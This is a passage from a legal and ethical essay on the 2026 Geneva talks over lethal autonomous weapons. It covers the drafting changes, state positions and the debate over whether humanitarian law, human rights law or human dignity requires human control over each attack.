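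On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the paragraph that had told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In a second machine-made transcript, also published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations refused to accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that "should" would have weakened obligations states already have. Switzerland considered the remaining text the minimum needed for further work and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil called further dilution untenable.

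Further dilution followed within two days. On Friday evening In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that let the group finish on its last official day, and the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch lists what the adopted report had lost:

- all references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
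- international law in general, in place of which the text refers only to humanitarian law.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia and the United States were not alone, at least on the scope of the law. The transcripts show that Canada backed American wording that would narrow it, the United Kingdom was ready to accept that wording, and Israel objected that the broader phrase could bring in obligations from other legal regimes.

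Under the consensus rule, Switzerland, Brazil or any other party could have blocked the result, whether it found the text too weak or too strong. But a state that wants a treaty loses more by using this veto than a state content with existing law, which can wait. A failed session would have left the group with nothing after three years and 30 days of formal meetings.

### What the agreed clause requires

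In den Bosch presented the report a week later to the committee preparing the Review Conference. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the clause requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". The report then specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and lists relevant measures.

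The duty falls on people, not on the weapon. The United Kingdom described the draft paragraphs as moving from the law, to the person it addresses, to the measures through which that person's judgement takes effect. In practice, this person is whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack. The draft debated that week allowed human beings to exercise control "directly or indirectly", which Canada understood to cover actions taken before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

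Delegations left the status of the measures unresolved. The ICRC insisted that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It pointed out that they are already very general and set no maximum area or duration. Canada regarded them as neither obligatory nor cumulative. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "include inter alia" would turn safeguards into options. A government could learn from the text that duration matters for the loitering drone, but not whether half an hour is too long.

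The effect of the narrower legal scope is not entirely clear. In den Bosch's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war, which is disputed. Human Rights Watch reads the final text as limited to humanitarian law. On either reading, the clause does not protect a person whom the police attack with an autonomous weapon in peacetime, one of the uses the ICRC fears most.

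For the argument about dignity, the more important loss is the reference to ethical considerations. The December draft also required a human assessing an attack to give due regard to ethics, which could have included dignity. The agreed clause calls for human judgement so that attacks will be lawful, and the report adds separate provisions on responsibility and accountability. Lawfulness and accountability are two of the three reasons for wanting human control. The clause offers little support for the third, the belief that even a lawful killing wrongs its victim if no human decided on it, and a state could fully comply with the clause while rejecting that belief.

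### Whether control before activation is enough

During consultations in 2025, In den Bosch asked delegations whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He then asked whether states, by using the term "context-appropriate", were acknowledging that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

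By September 2026 most of the delegations that addressed the point had accepted that people can exercise control through decisions made before an attack. Israel thought that people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada accepted indirect control taken before an attack. Even the ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, though it held that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

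An Irish amendment would have gone further, requiring that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this contradicted the notion of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and no human could usefully intervene. That example holds for a ship's gun, but it does not justify rejecting the requirement for every system. A drone that searches for half an hour gives a person time to intervene if it has a data link, and it would still be autonomous under such supervision. The group could have required supervision in slow attacks and made an exception for fast ones.

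Control exercised only before activation seems able to satisfy the clause, provided that the people responsible know enough at that moment to anticipate the weapon's effects and keep them within the law. The clause is closer to Horowitz and Scharre's definition, which depends on what the commander knows at launch, than to definitions that require a means of aborting an attack. Similarly, the "and/or" in the December draft's deactivation measure would have allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead of a person able to switch the weapon off. The loitering drone could have met that measure by destroying itself after 30 minutes, even though nobody can recall it.

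The commander would probably still fail at the edge of a town, because she can't know which vehicles will drive into the search area. The December draft prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to In den Bosch, the agreed text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. She could meet that requirement over empty desert with good intelligence. The final cuts removed a separate requirement that the weapon's workings be explainable, so a drone whose target recognition nobody can explain may pass as long as tests show where and what it tends to strike.

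### Decision-support systems and the edge of the definition

The text applies only to lethal autonomous weapons systems, so its scope depends on how it characterises them. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can perform all three tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator intervening in them.

On the final Friday, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the characterisation. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he told delegates, according to the United Nations transcript. He explained that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose for which engineers designed a system or on its main function. The group had considered proposals along those lines and not adopted them.

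The software that recommends targets to the approving officer falls outside this characterisation, because no combination of weapon and software performs all three tasks. The Geneva clause therefore does not cover the ten seconds he spends on each target, although the law of war applies to every strike he approves.

Suppose instead that an army connects the same software directly to armed drones. The officer still approves each strike, but a setting would allow the drones to proceed without him. On In den Bosch's reading, the system is now an autonomous weapon, even if nobody ever changes the setting. This reading prevents a state from keeping a weapon outside the text by promising to keep a human in the loop. But "capable of" is hard to apply when the missing capability is software. If engineers could remove the approval step with a day's programming, it is unclear whether the system is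 already capable of working without it.

The understanding also addresses weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the phrase means a group which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it chooses among them, it remains within the characterisation. The United States draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Both lines share a weakness, because two drones that behave identically might fall on different sides depending on the commander's order. An order to attack "the armoured column near the bridge" may take the weapon outside the Geneva text, while an order to attack "armoured vehicles near the bridge" does not.

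Under the December draft, states were to prevent and mitigate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Oddly, this applied only to autonomous weapons, where often nobody has a recommendation to scrutinise, and not to decision-support systems, where the approving officer has one every time. There is a practical case for leaving those systems out, since states had asked the group to deal with autonomous weapons, and a text that also regulated intelligence software would probably have been even harder to agree on.

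### The American formula and the Turkish statement

The United States has had its own wording since before the Geneva talks began. Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection, still cites the version of 25 January 2023, which the White House ordered the department to update in June 2026. He observes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved to the operator.

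| | US directive | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Geneva report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement |
| Weapons covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Lethal autonomous | Lethal autonomous |
| Design and development | Covered | Covered | References removed |
| Force | Binds the US Department of Defense | Provisional draft | Binds nobody |

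The two formulas are equally flexible, since "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" both let the human role vary with the weapon and the situation, and neither sets a minimum. The American formula omits "control", a word the United States opposed in 2019 and accepted in 2026. That concession may have been small, because the new word order in the agreed phrase keeps "human judgment" intact and leaves "control" by itself.

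The United States places stricter demands on itself over weapons design than the Geneva report places on any state. Its 2023 directive applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment" of weapons, as shown in the annotated edition by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development were removed from the Geneva text under pressure from states including the United States. The two positions are consistent if the United States objects mainly to international rules on what its engineers do. It can also rewrite its own directive whenever it wants, which it could not do with a treaty.

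Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate read out the terms on which it would join the consensus. She said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. She also said that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that a given state already has. This matters for Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on precautions in attack in most detail. She added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

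The Turkish statement is hard to dismiss as eccentric because supporters of the report described the text in similar terms, although one state cannot settle the meaning of a text that 128 states adopted. Portugal, which was happy with the draft of 3 September, reminded delegates that "we are not codifying or developing new international law". France called the text a compilation of elements for a possible instrument and not a treaty.

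### The votes and the new mandate

Outside Geneva, support for new rules has been overwhelming for some time. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another that called on states to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in favour by the ICRC's count. No state has a veto in the Assembly, which explains both the large majorities and their limited effect. Its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so no state has a duty to follow them, even if it voted for them.

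Fewer states backed the rolling text in Geneva than voted for the resolution in New York, evidently because offering to negotiate from a particular draft is a greater commitment. In September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaigning coalition, counted more than 70 by August 2026, and Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 after the final session. Seventy of the 76 are parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

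The group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. When the conference closed early on Saturday 21 November, the parties had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

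The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. According to the same report, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement that most of the parties wanted.

The group's new mandate goes beyond the one that expired in 2026. The group had been formulating elements of an instrument, and it now has to develop the instrument itself. Anews reported that it may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, could fairly say that the path to a binding instrument was still open. But the parties will decide on any such recommendation by consensus, and a protocol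 would bind only the states that join it.

### How far a standard is emerging

A political standard has emerged, at least in outline. In 2019 the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom did not want the words "human control" in the guiding principles. In 2026 all four joined a consensus that control and human judgement are needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. Russia, which sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, told the preparatory committee that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance, but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. A government that announced it would use such weapons with no human control would now contradict a text it had accepted, and other states could hold that against it.

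International law can develop through custom as well as treaties, but custom requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. The report is poor evidence of such a belief. Türkiye expressly denied that its acceptance showed any of the text's formulations to be settled customary law, and according to an article for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law. If a rule were emerging, one would also expect successive drafts to become steadily firmer, but they did not. The November 2024 text included a ban on using weapons without human control, which was gone by December 2025, and several details that would have made the remaining clause easier to apply were removed in the last week of talks.

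The ICRC agrees with Türkiye that the clause is not a new standard. It told delegates that the requirement to control a weapon's effects comes from rules that already bind anyone who uses a weapon. Türkiye concludes that the clause cannot change how states use their weapons, while the ICRC holds that existing law already demands a good deal of control. In the ICRC's view, a state that ignored the clause would probably be breaking the law even if the talks in Geneva never produced a treaty.

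## Whether existing law already requires human control

The ICRC holds that humanitarian law already demands a good deal of human control, but it still wants a new treaty. Some states that see no need for a treaty say that existing law is sufficient, which is different from saying that it requires human control. The United States, for instance, holds that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, but also that human control is not an end in itself under humanitarian law treaties.

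Lawyers who think existing law already requires human control have looked for that requirement in the rules of attack, the principle of humanity and human rights law. All three offer some support for keeping people involved, but none clearly requires a person to decide on each engagement.

### Rules addressed to people

The argument from the rules of attack rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty to verify targets on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", the words Roff and Moyes relied on. On this reading, those who plan or decide are people, so they may not let a weapon judge whether a target is a military objective. The duty is also customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

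Those who accept this argument disagree about when people must make the judgement. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a 2018 post for the European Society of International Law, holds that humans must make legal judgements in real time whenever they use force. It infers that engineers have a duty not to build weapons capable of making targeting decisions. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* argues that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, because it judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would have done, but where is still an open question. The ICRC takes a position between these two, that people must make the judgement before the weapon is activated.

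Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that people who bear a legal duty need not do the work themselves. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis, which a machine may carry out if it can do so well enough. The commanders who send the weapon, and the officials who reviewed and approved it, remain responsible for the result. In the same way, a company director who must file accurate accounts can leave the arithmetic to software and still answer for its errors. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be an end in itself.

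The drafting history does not settle the matter. When delegates negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, several worried that the phrase "those who plan or decide" would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. They evidently assumed that an officer of some rank would decide, which favours reading the phrase as referring only to humans. But they were debating which ranks should be responsible, so it is hard to infer that they meant to exclude machines.

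In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, also from 2020, Jensen adds that states have not agreed that a human must select and engage targets, and concludes that the law does not currently require it. The lack of agreement is good evidence against a new customary rule, which would need general acceptance. It is weaker evidence about a treaty already in force, since parties can disagree about what the treaty requires and still be bound by it.

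*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) tests the ICRC's position in the most detail. It divides the duty of verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether a kind of object is a military objective in law, and establishing that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. With the Israeli Harpy, people complete the legal classification before launch. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set how closely a signal must match the stored signatures. The Harpy then searches for emissions, compares them with those signatures and picks out a particular radar.

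The commander of the loitering drone shares the work with it in the same way. She has classified enemy armoured vehicles as lawful targets, but she cannot classify the particular vehicle the drone will hit. Sari concludes that anyone who reserves all legal assessments to people must either hold that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe, or let the machine complete part of the verification, as Sari prefers.

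This conclusion may be hasty. If the commander has good intelligence that every armoured vehicle within reach of an empty stretch of desert belongs to the enemy, it seems reasonable to say that she has verified all of them, including the one the drone hits. At the edge of a town she doesn't know this, so the drone has to do any verification.

Sari does not give commanders a free hand either. If people could verify a target more reliably than the machine, they must take part unless the military cost would clearly outweigh the benefit. Proportionality creates a further difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm to civilians near a target before knowing which target it is. Sari sees three ways to comply:

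- The weapon sends its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself, which he thinks is beyond current AI.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which severely limits its usefulness.

The commander who cannot communicate with her drone after launch has to rely on the last of these. So existing law can require a human decision in practice without containing a rule that reserves decisions to humans. But it requires fewer human decisions as machines improve, which is a problem for anyone relying on it to preserve human control. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. If he is right, the rules of attack may one day require no human decision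 about a particular target.

A new treaty would not necessarily settle the dispute between the ICRC and Jensen. In 2024 states told the UN Secretary-General that people should be able to exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires. Masoud Zamani points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation* (2025) that it is unclear whether this means only the existing rules or also new ones. If it means only the existing rules, the phrase leaves the dispute unresolved.

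### Discretion that a state may not bind in advance

The international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue in a 2016 chapter that autonomous weapons are unlawful, a conclusion Sari expects most of his opponents to avoid. They reason that the law requires a state to exercise discretion when it uses lethal force, and that an automated system cannot do this.

Lieblich and Benvenisti draw on administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their powers. In many legal systems, an official who has discretion must be willing to consider each case and may not bind herself to a rigid rule. If a statute allows a housing officer to make exceptions, she cannot decide in January to refuse every request she receives that year. Lieblich and Benvenisti apply the same principle to killing, arguing that a state that programs a weapon and releases it has decided in advance what it will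 do to people whose circumstances it has not yet considered.

Jensen's reply does not answer this argument. A machine might apply every rule governing attacks more accurately than a soldier, but that would not show that anyone had exercised discretion over the case.

A principle for governing citizens less clearly applies to fighting enemies. States have long accepted some weapons that commit them to an attack in advance. An army that lays an anti-vehicle mine decides in advance to attack whichever vehicle drives over it, perhaps weeks later, and the law restricts these mines but does not ban them. If states already had a general duty to consider each target afresh, their right to lay these mines would be hard to explain. Lieblich and Benvenisti could treat mines as an exception that states have regulated separately, but they would still need to show that states accept the general duty.

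### The Martens clause and the principle of humanity

The Martens clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. States put it in the preamble to the conference's convention on land warfare, and Additional Protocol I contains a version of it. Under the clause, custom and "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. This makes it harder for a state to argue that it may do whatever no treaty forbids.

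Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, set out how an argument for human control could use it:

1. No rule of humanitarian law specifically allows or prohibits autonomous weapons, so the law has a gap.
2. The principle of humanity can fill the gap, either through the Martens clause or as a general principle of law.
3. Humanity in war includes the freedom to spare a lawful target, so the principle requires a human who can exercise that freedom.

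The International Court of Justice has relied on humanity as a general principle at least once. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, it cited "elementary considerations of humanity" in finding that Albania should have warned ships about a minefield in its waters.

A critic could deny that the law has a gap. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the same court found no rule that makes a weapon unlawful unless states have specifically authorised it. On that view, autonomous weapons are subject to the ordinary rules of attack and need no further permission. Lawyers also disagree about the legal effect of the Martens clause, and commonly assume that general principles of humanitarian law do not create new duties by themselves.

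But the argument's weakest point is its assumption about what humanity requires. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, thinks the clause may favour autonomous weapons if they reduce harm to civilians. Humanity could mean fewer deaths or preserving the chance of mercy, and the clause does not specify which matters more when the two conflict.

The large United Nations majorities for new rules are weak evidence that the "public conscience" already makes human control a legal requirement, since states may vote to negotiate a rule because they think it does not yet exist.

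There is a precedent for deriving a specific duty from the principles of humanity and military necessity. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so, and no explicit rule obliges soldiers to capture rather than kill them, even when capture would be easy. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC used these principles to fill this gap. It concluded that soldiers must use the least harmful means available, even against a lawful target.

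An argument for human control would need roughly this method, but according to Shany and Shereshevsky, key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance. W. Hays Parks, a veteran American military lawyer, published a critique whose title included the words "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". If states would not accept the ICRC's view that they must capture rather than kill when they easily can, they are unlikely to accept legal scholars' view that they must keep a person in charge of every attack.

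Shany and Shereshevsky think their own case is stronger. Before the guidance, humanitarian law was generally understood to contain no duty to use the least harmful means, whereas nobody disputes their premise that the law of war permits attacks without requiring them. But their conclusion can still be disputed. The commander of the loitering drone can use her freedom not to attack by declining to launch it. They need a further argument to show that the law also guarantees her a chance to hold back once the drone has found a vehicle.

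Shany and Shereshevsky also acknowledge that humanitarian lawyers who derive new duties from the principle of humanity may encourage military lawyers to derive new permissions from military necessity, such as permission to attack a militant group's financial assets or to refuse relief operations. Soldiers also find clear rules easier to follow than broad principles. For these reasons, Shany and Shereshevsky would rather have new rules written for autonomous weapons than reinterpret the existing ones. They turn to human rights law largely because new rules may come too late or not at all.

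### The right to life in General Comment 36

The rule against arbitrary killing is in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on these rights. A body of independent experts, the Human Rights Committee, monitors the treaty and publishes its interpretations as general comments, which carry weight but do not bind states. Three paragraphs of General Comment 36, on the right to life, matter here:

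- **Paragraph 3** rejects a narrow reading of the right and includes an entitlement to "enjoy a life with dignity".
- **Paragraph 9** recognises the central importance of personal autonomy to human dignity.
- **Paragraph 65** warns that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions. States should not develop and operate them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life.

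Shany and Shereshevsky connect these paragraphs by reasoning that if the right to life protects dignity, and dignity depends on human agency, a weapon that leaves nobody able to spare its target may violate that right. The South African lawyer Christof Heyns had earlier argued that the right to life requires a deliberate human decision to use force. Heyns and Shany both sat on the committee when it adopted the comment, so the comment is not wholly independent support for their views.

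The connection is also rather loose. Paragraph 9 mentions autonomy in a passage about suicide and assisted dying, where it means people's control over their own lives, not a soldier's freedom to spare someone else. Paragraph 65 does discuss weapons, but it calls for an assessment before states use them, comparable to the legal review of new weapons under Additional Protocol I, and does not determine the outcome. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the comment raises questions without giving definitive answers, and that it is therefore doubtful whether human rights law imposes a duty of human control.

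### Which law is more specific

Even if human rights law contains such a duty, the duty is relevant here only if it applies on the battlefield. Lawyers first try to read human rights law and humanitarian law consistently. If that fails, they apply the principle of *lex specialis*, under which the more specific law prevails. For example, a special rule for ambulances overrides a general ban on vehicles in a park. In the conduct of hostilities, humanitarian law is usually the more specific of the two.

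Shany and Shereshevsky propose to apply the principle issue by issue. Humanitarian law has few rules on privacy and data protection, so some scholars look to human rights law on those subjects even during a war. Shany and Shereshevsky think human control is similar, because human rights law supports the requirement while humanitarian law neither supports nor opposes it. In their view, the two do not conflict, and human rights law is the more specific on this question.

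The proposal depends on how one interprets the lack of a rule on human control in humanitarian law. Targeting, unlike privacy, is central to the law of war, which has detailed rules on whom soldiers may attack and with what precautions. The lack of a rule on human control may mean that states left the matter open to human rights law, or it may equally mean that an attack is lawful if it satisfies the detailed rules. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions in hostilities and that states may not accept their reading.

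The proposal also conflicts with the argument from Article 57. If the rules of attack already reserve targeting judgements to people, humanitarian law covers human control and leaves no gap for human rights law to fill. An advocate could therefore put forward the two arguments only as alternatives.

Human rights treaties may also not apply to strikes abroad. They protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and states often dispute whether this includes someone they attack in another country. The crew of an armoured vehicle hit by a drone might therefore have no claim under these treaties against the state that sent it.

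Shany and Shereshevsky's other major concession is that the right can be outweighed. Most human rights can give way to sufficiently strong competing considerations, and they include the right to life among them. A state could argue that its autonomous weapons follow the law of war better than human operators do. If it met the heavy burden of justifying this, it could use the weapons without human control. Their argument therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of human control more readily than a complete ban on weapons without it.

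The case that existing law already requires human control is much stronger in ordinary policing, where humanitarian law does not apply. The ICRC (2026) believes that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law. When a weapon is set in advance to fire at anyone who matches a profile, it is hard to show that a warning or an arrest would not have been enough.

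Lawyers often disagree about which body of law should govern military occupation and counter-terrorism operations. If an army installed an autonomous gun at a checkpoint in occupied territory, the army might treat an approaching driver as a military target, while the driver's family might insist on the standards that apply to police. Under those standards, the army would have to show that killing the driver was a last resort, which would be very difficult if nobody had considered an alternative before the gun fired.

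## Why killing without a human decision might violate dignity

The driver's family could object that the gun at the checkpoint killed a man who was no threat. An objection based on dignity would still apply if he had been an enemy soldier whom the army was free to kill. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" Even if autonomous weapons can pick out lawful targets better than people can, he thinks it may be wrong to give them power over life and death.

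Dignity, in the sense most relevant here, is the worth every person has simply by being a person. In *Autonomous weapons systems: A threat to human dignity?* (2018), a post for the ICRC's blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop traces this idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have an inner worth beyond any price because they can govern their actions by moral principles. But people also use the word for self-respect and social standing, which others can damage. Amanda Sharkey notes the resulting paradox in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019): people say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody can take a person's dignity away. If dignity in the main sense cannot be lost, then saying that a weapon "violates" it can only mean that somebody who uses the weapon fails to respect it.

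There are at least four arguments that killing without a human decision violates dignity, and Heyns moves between all of them within a few pages. They differ on whose dignity is at stake and what a person would have to do to respect it.

### Machines cannot grasp what a life is worth

1. Only a being that can understand the worth of a human life may decide to end one.
2. No machine can understand this.
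3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the machine makes the decision.
4. The killing therefore violates that person's dignity.

Heyns writes that machines have neither morality nor mortality. He concedes that some humans do not value life, but thinks machines by their nature never can. He compares this to criminal courts, where he believes people would still regard justice as something computers cannot dispense, even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's. In a 2013 passage that Pop quotes, Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn similarly say that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill "is to abandon the concept of human dignity". They add that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow the values of its programmers.

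A small amount of human involvement would satisfy this argument. The dignity at stake is the target's, and the premises require only that the decision be made by a being who understands the worth of a life. The decision-maker doesn't have to think hard or know much about the target. A tired gunner who fires without a second thought still has this understanding.

The third premise is doubtful. Shany and Shereshevsky, citing Heller, ask how a soldier's decision on the battlefield differs morally from the decision of the people who programmed and deployed an autonomous weapon, if the target is lawful in both cases. If a machine can only follow its programmers' values, as Johnson and Axinn say, it seems that people decided to kill and used the machine to do it. The commander who launches the loitering drone understands the worth of a life as well as any rifleman. She never decided on the particular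 crew that the drone kills, but the objection then becomes that nobody considered those people, which is a different argument.

The objection could also rest on the machine's rank instead of its lack of understanding. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes human dignity as a high rank, once reserved for nobles, that everyone now shares. Pop suggests that on this view it might be an insult to die at the hands of a lower being. She finds this hard to believe, because it implies that a virus violates the dignity of the people it kills. One could reply that somebody always sends a weapon, which is rarely true of a virus. But then the wrong lies in the sender's conduct, so what the machine can understand no longer matters much.

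### A person must deliberate before killing

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war already presupposes human judgement. In the version that Heyns adopts, his argument is roughly this:

1. People have no authority to kill without applying their minds to the decision.
2. Nobody can delegate an authority that they do not have.
3. A commander who leaves the decision to a machine has not applied her mind to it, and neither has anyone else.
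4. The killing is therefore arbitrary, even if the target was lawful.

According to Amanda Sharkey, Asaro thinks no machine can supply the missing judgement because the rules of war, unlike those of chess, need interpretation. For example, the ICRC's guidance allows an attack on a civilian only if his actions would directly cause enough harm and are meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be planting a bomb or clearing a drain, and somebody has to weigh the evidence and consider other explanations before deciding which.

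The main victim is again the target, but Heyns thinks the attacker's side also suffers. He believes dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and to answer for them, and that people give this up when they let machines kill in their name. In a line that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Asaro says that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes", so delegating killing to machines would also harm humanity's practice of justice as a whole.

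This argument requires much more of the human than the argument from the worth of a life does. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) draws on Asaro and others for conditions, such as having enough time to deliberate, that resemble the stricter definitions of meaningful human control.

The question about soldiers and programmers is awkward here too. Engineers and planners may deliberate for months about what an autonomous weapon should attack, while a rifleman may have half a second. Heyns answers, much as Lieblich and Benvenisti do, that the engineers and planners are deciding in advance about cases they have not seen. He offers two legal comparisons:

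- **The mandatory death penalty.** Many lawyers think it violates the right to life for a legislature to decide in advance that every defendant who meets certain criteria must die. A judge has to consider whether another punishment would do.
- **The hijacked airliner.** In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a civilian aircraft in an attack like those of 11 September 2001. One of its grounds was the dignity of the people on board.

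These comparisons show that a decision made in advance can be wrong even when it might save lives. But a defendant is entitled to a judgement on his own case, and the passengers have done nothing to make themselves targets. By contrast, Heyns himself points out that the law of war lets commanders attack enemy soldiers as a category, without identifying individuals. The comparisons therefore seem stronger for civilians near a target than for the crew of an armoured vehicle.

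Heyns is also more flexible than his language about "death by algorithm" suggests. He wants deliberation somewhere in the process, though not necessarily before each release of force. He imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians, and a weapon that can go in, recognise the commander and attack only him. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, since a person has chosen the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after deployment. Someone who accepts the argument from deliberation can therefore let a machine find the target and fire, provided a person has recently decided on that target.

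### Weapons that treat people as objects

1. To respect a person's dignity, others must never treat that person merely as an object.
2. An autonomous weapon reduces its target to data that match a profile.
3. Anyone who uses such a weapon against people treats them as objects and so violates their dignity.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer make this argument for both combatants and civilians and cite the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of Germany's constitution. Perišić writes that Johnson and Axinn liken an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

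The philosopher Leonard Kahn develops the comparison with pest control in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), although he does not endorse the conclusion drawn from it. He imagines a university that has bought a derelict building infested with disease-carrying vermin. Few people would mind if the university sent in an autonomous robot to exterminate them, but many would be horrified if an army sent a similar robot against people, even if the robot made no mistakes and caused no more pain than a soldier would. The argument is that using the robot expresses contempt for the people it kills.

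Rosert and Sauer think that how people die matters to the dying, and even more to the society that kills them. They fear that a society will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if no soldier has to carry the psychological burden of killing. They also have a good tactical reason for preferring the argument from dignity, though it is not evidence that the argument is sound. Campaigners usually object that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, but better technology might one day remove that objection, which also implies that attacking combatants with these weapons is acceptable.

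Pop doubts that the argument identifies anything special about autonomous weapons. A missile, a drone strike or an air raid also ends a person's ability to make choices, and she found no satisfactory account of why an autonomous weapon is worse in this respect. Kahn's example suggests an answer, since contempt is a wrong in addition to the death. But contempt is an attitude people have, and a commander may send a drone to put fewer of her own soldiers at risk, without despising anybody. The argument must then be that using the drone is insulting whatever she intended. That may be true, just as a careless joke can insult someone, but it makes the wrong seem less serious than Rosert and Sauer suggest.

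The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher is the leading critic of the appeal to dignity. According to Amanda Sharkey's summary of his 2016 chapter, he objects to what he calls inflationary uses of the word, in which dignity belongs to the human species or stands for the whole of morality. He thinks only individuals have dignity, which consists of a few basic rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. He considers civilians the most likely to have their dignity violated, since soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Even for civilians, he thinks the violation would lie in the intense dread that unpredictable weapons can cause, and remotely piloted drones can cause such dread too.

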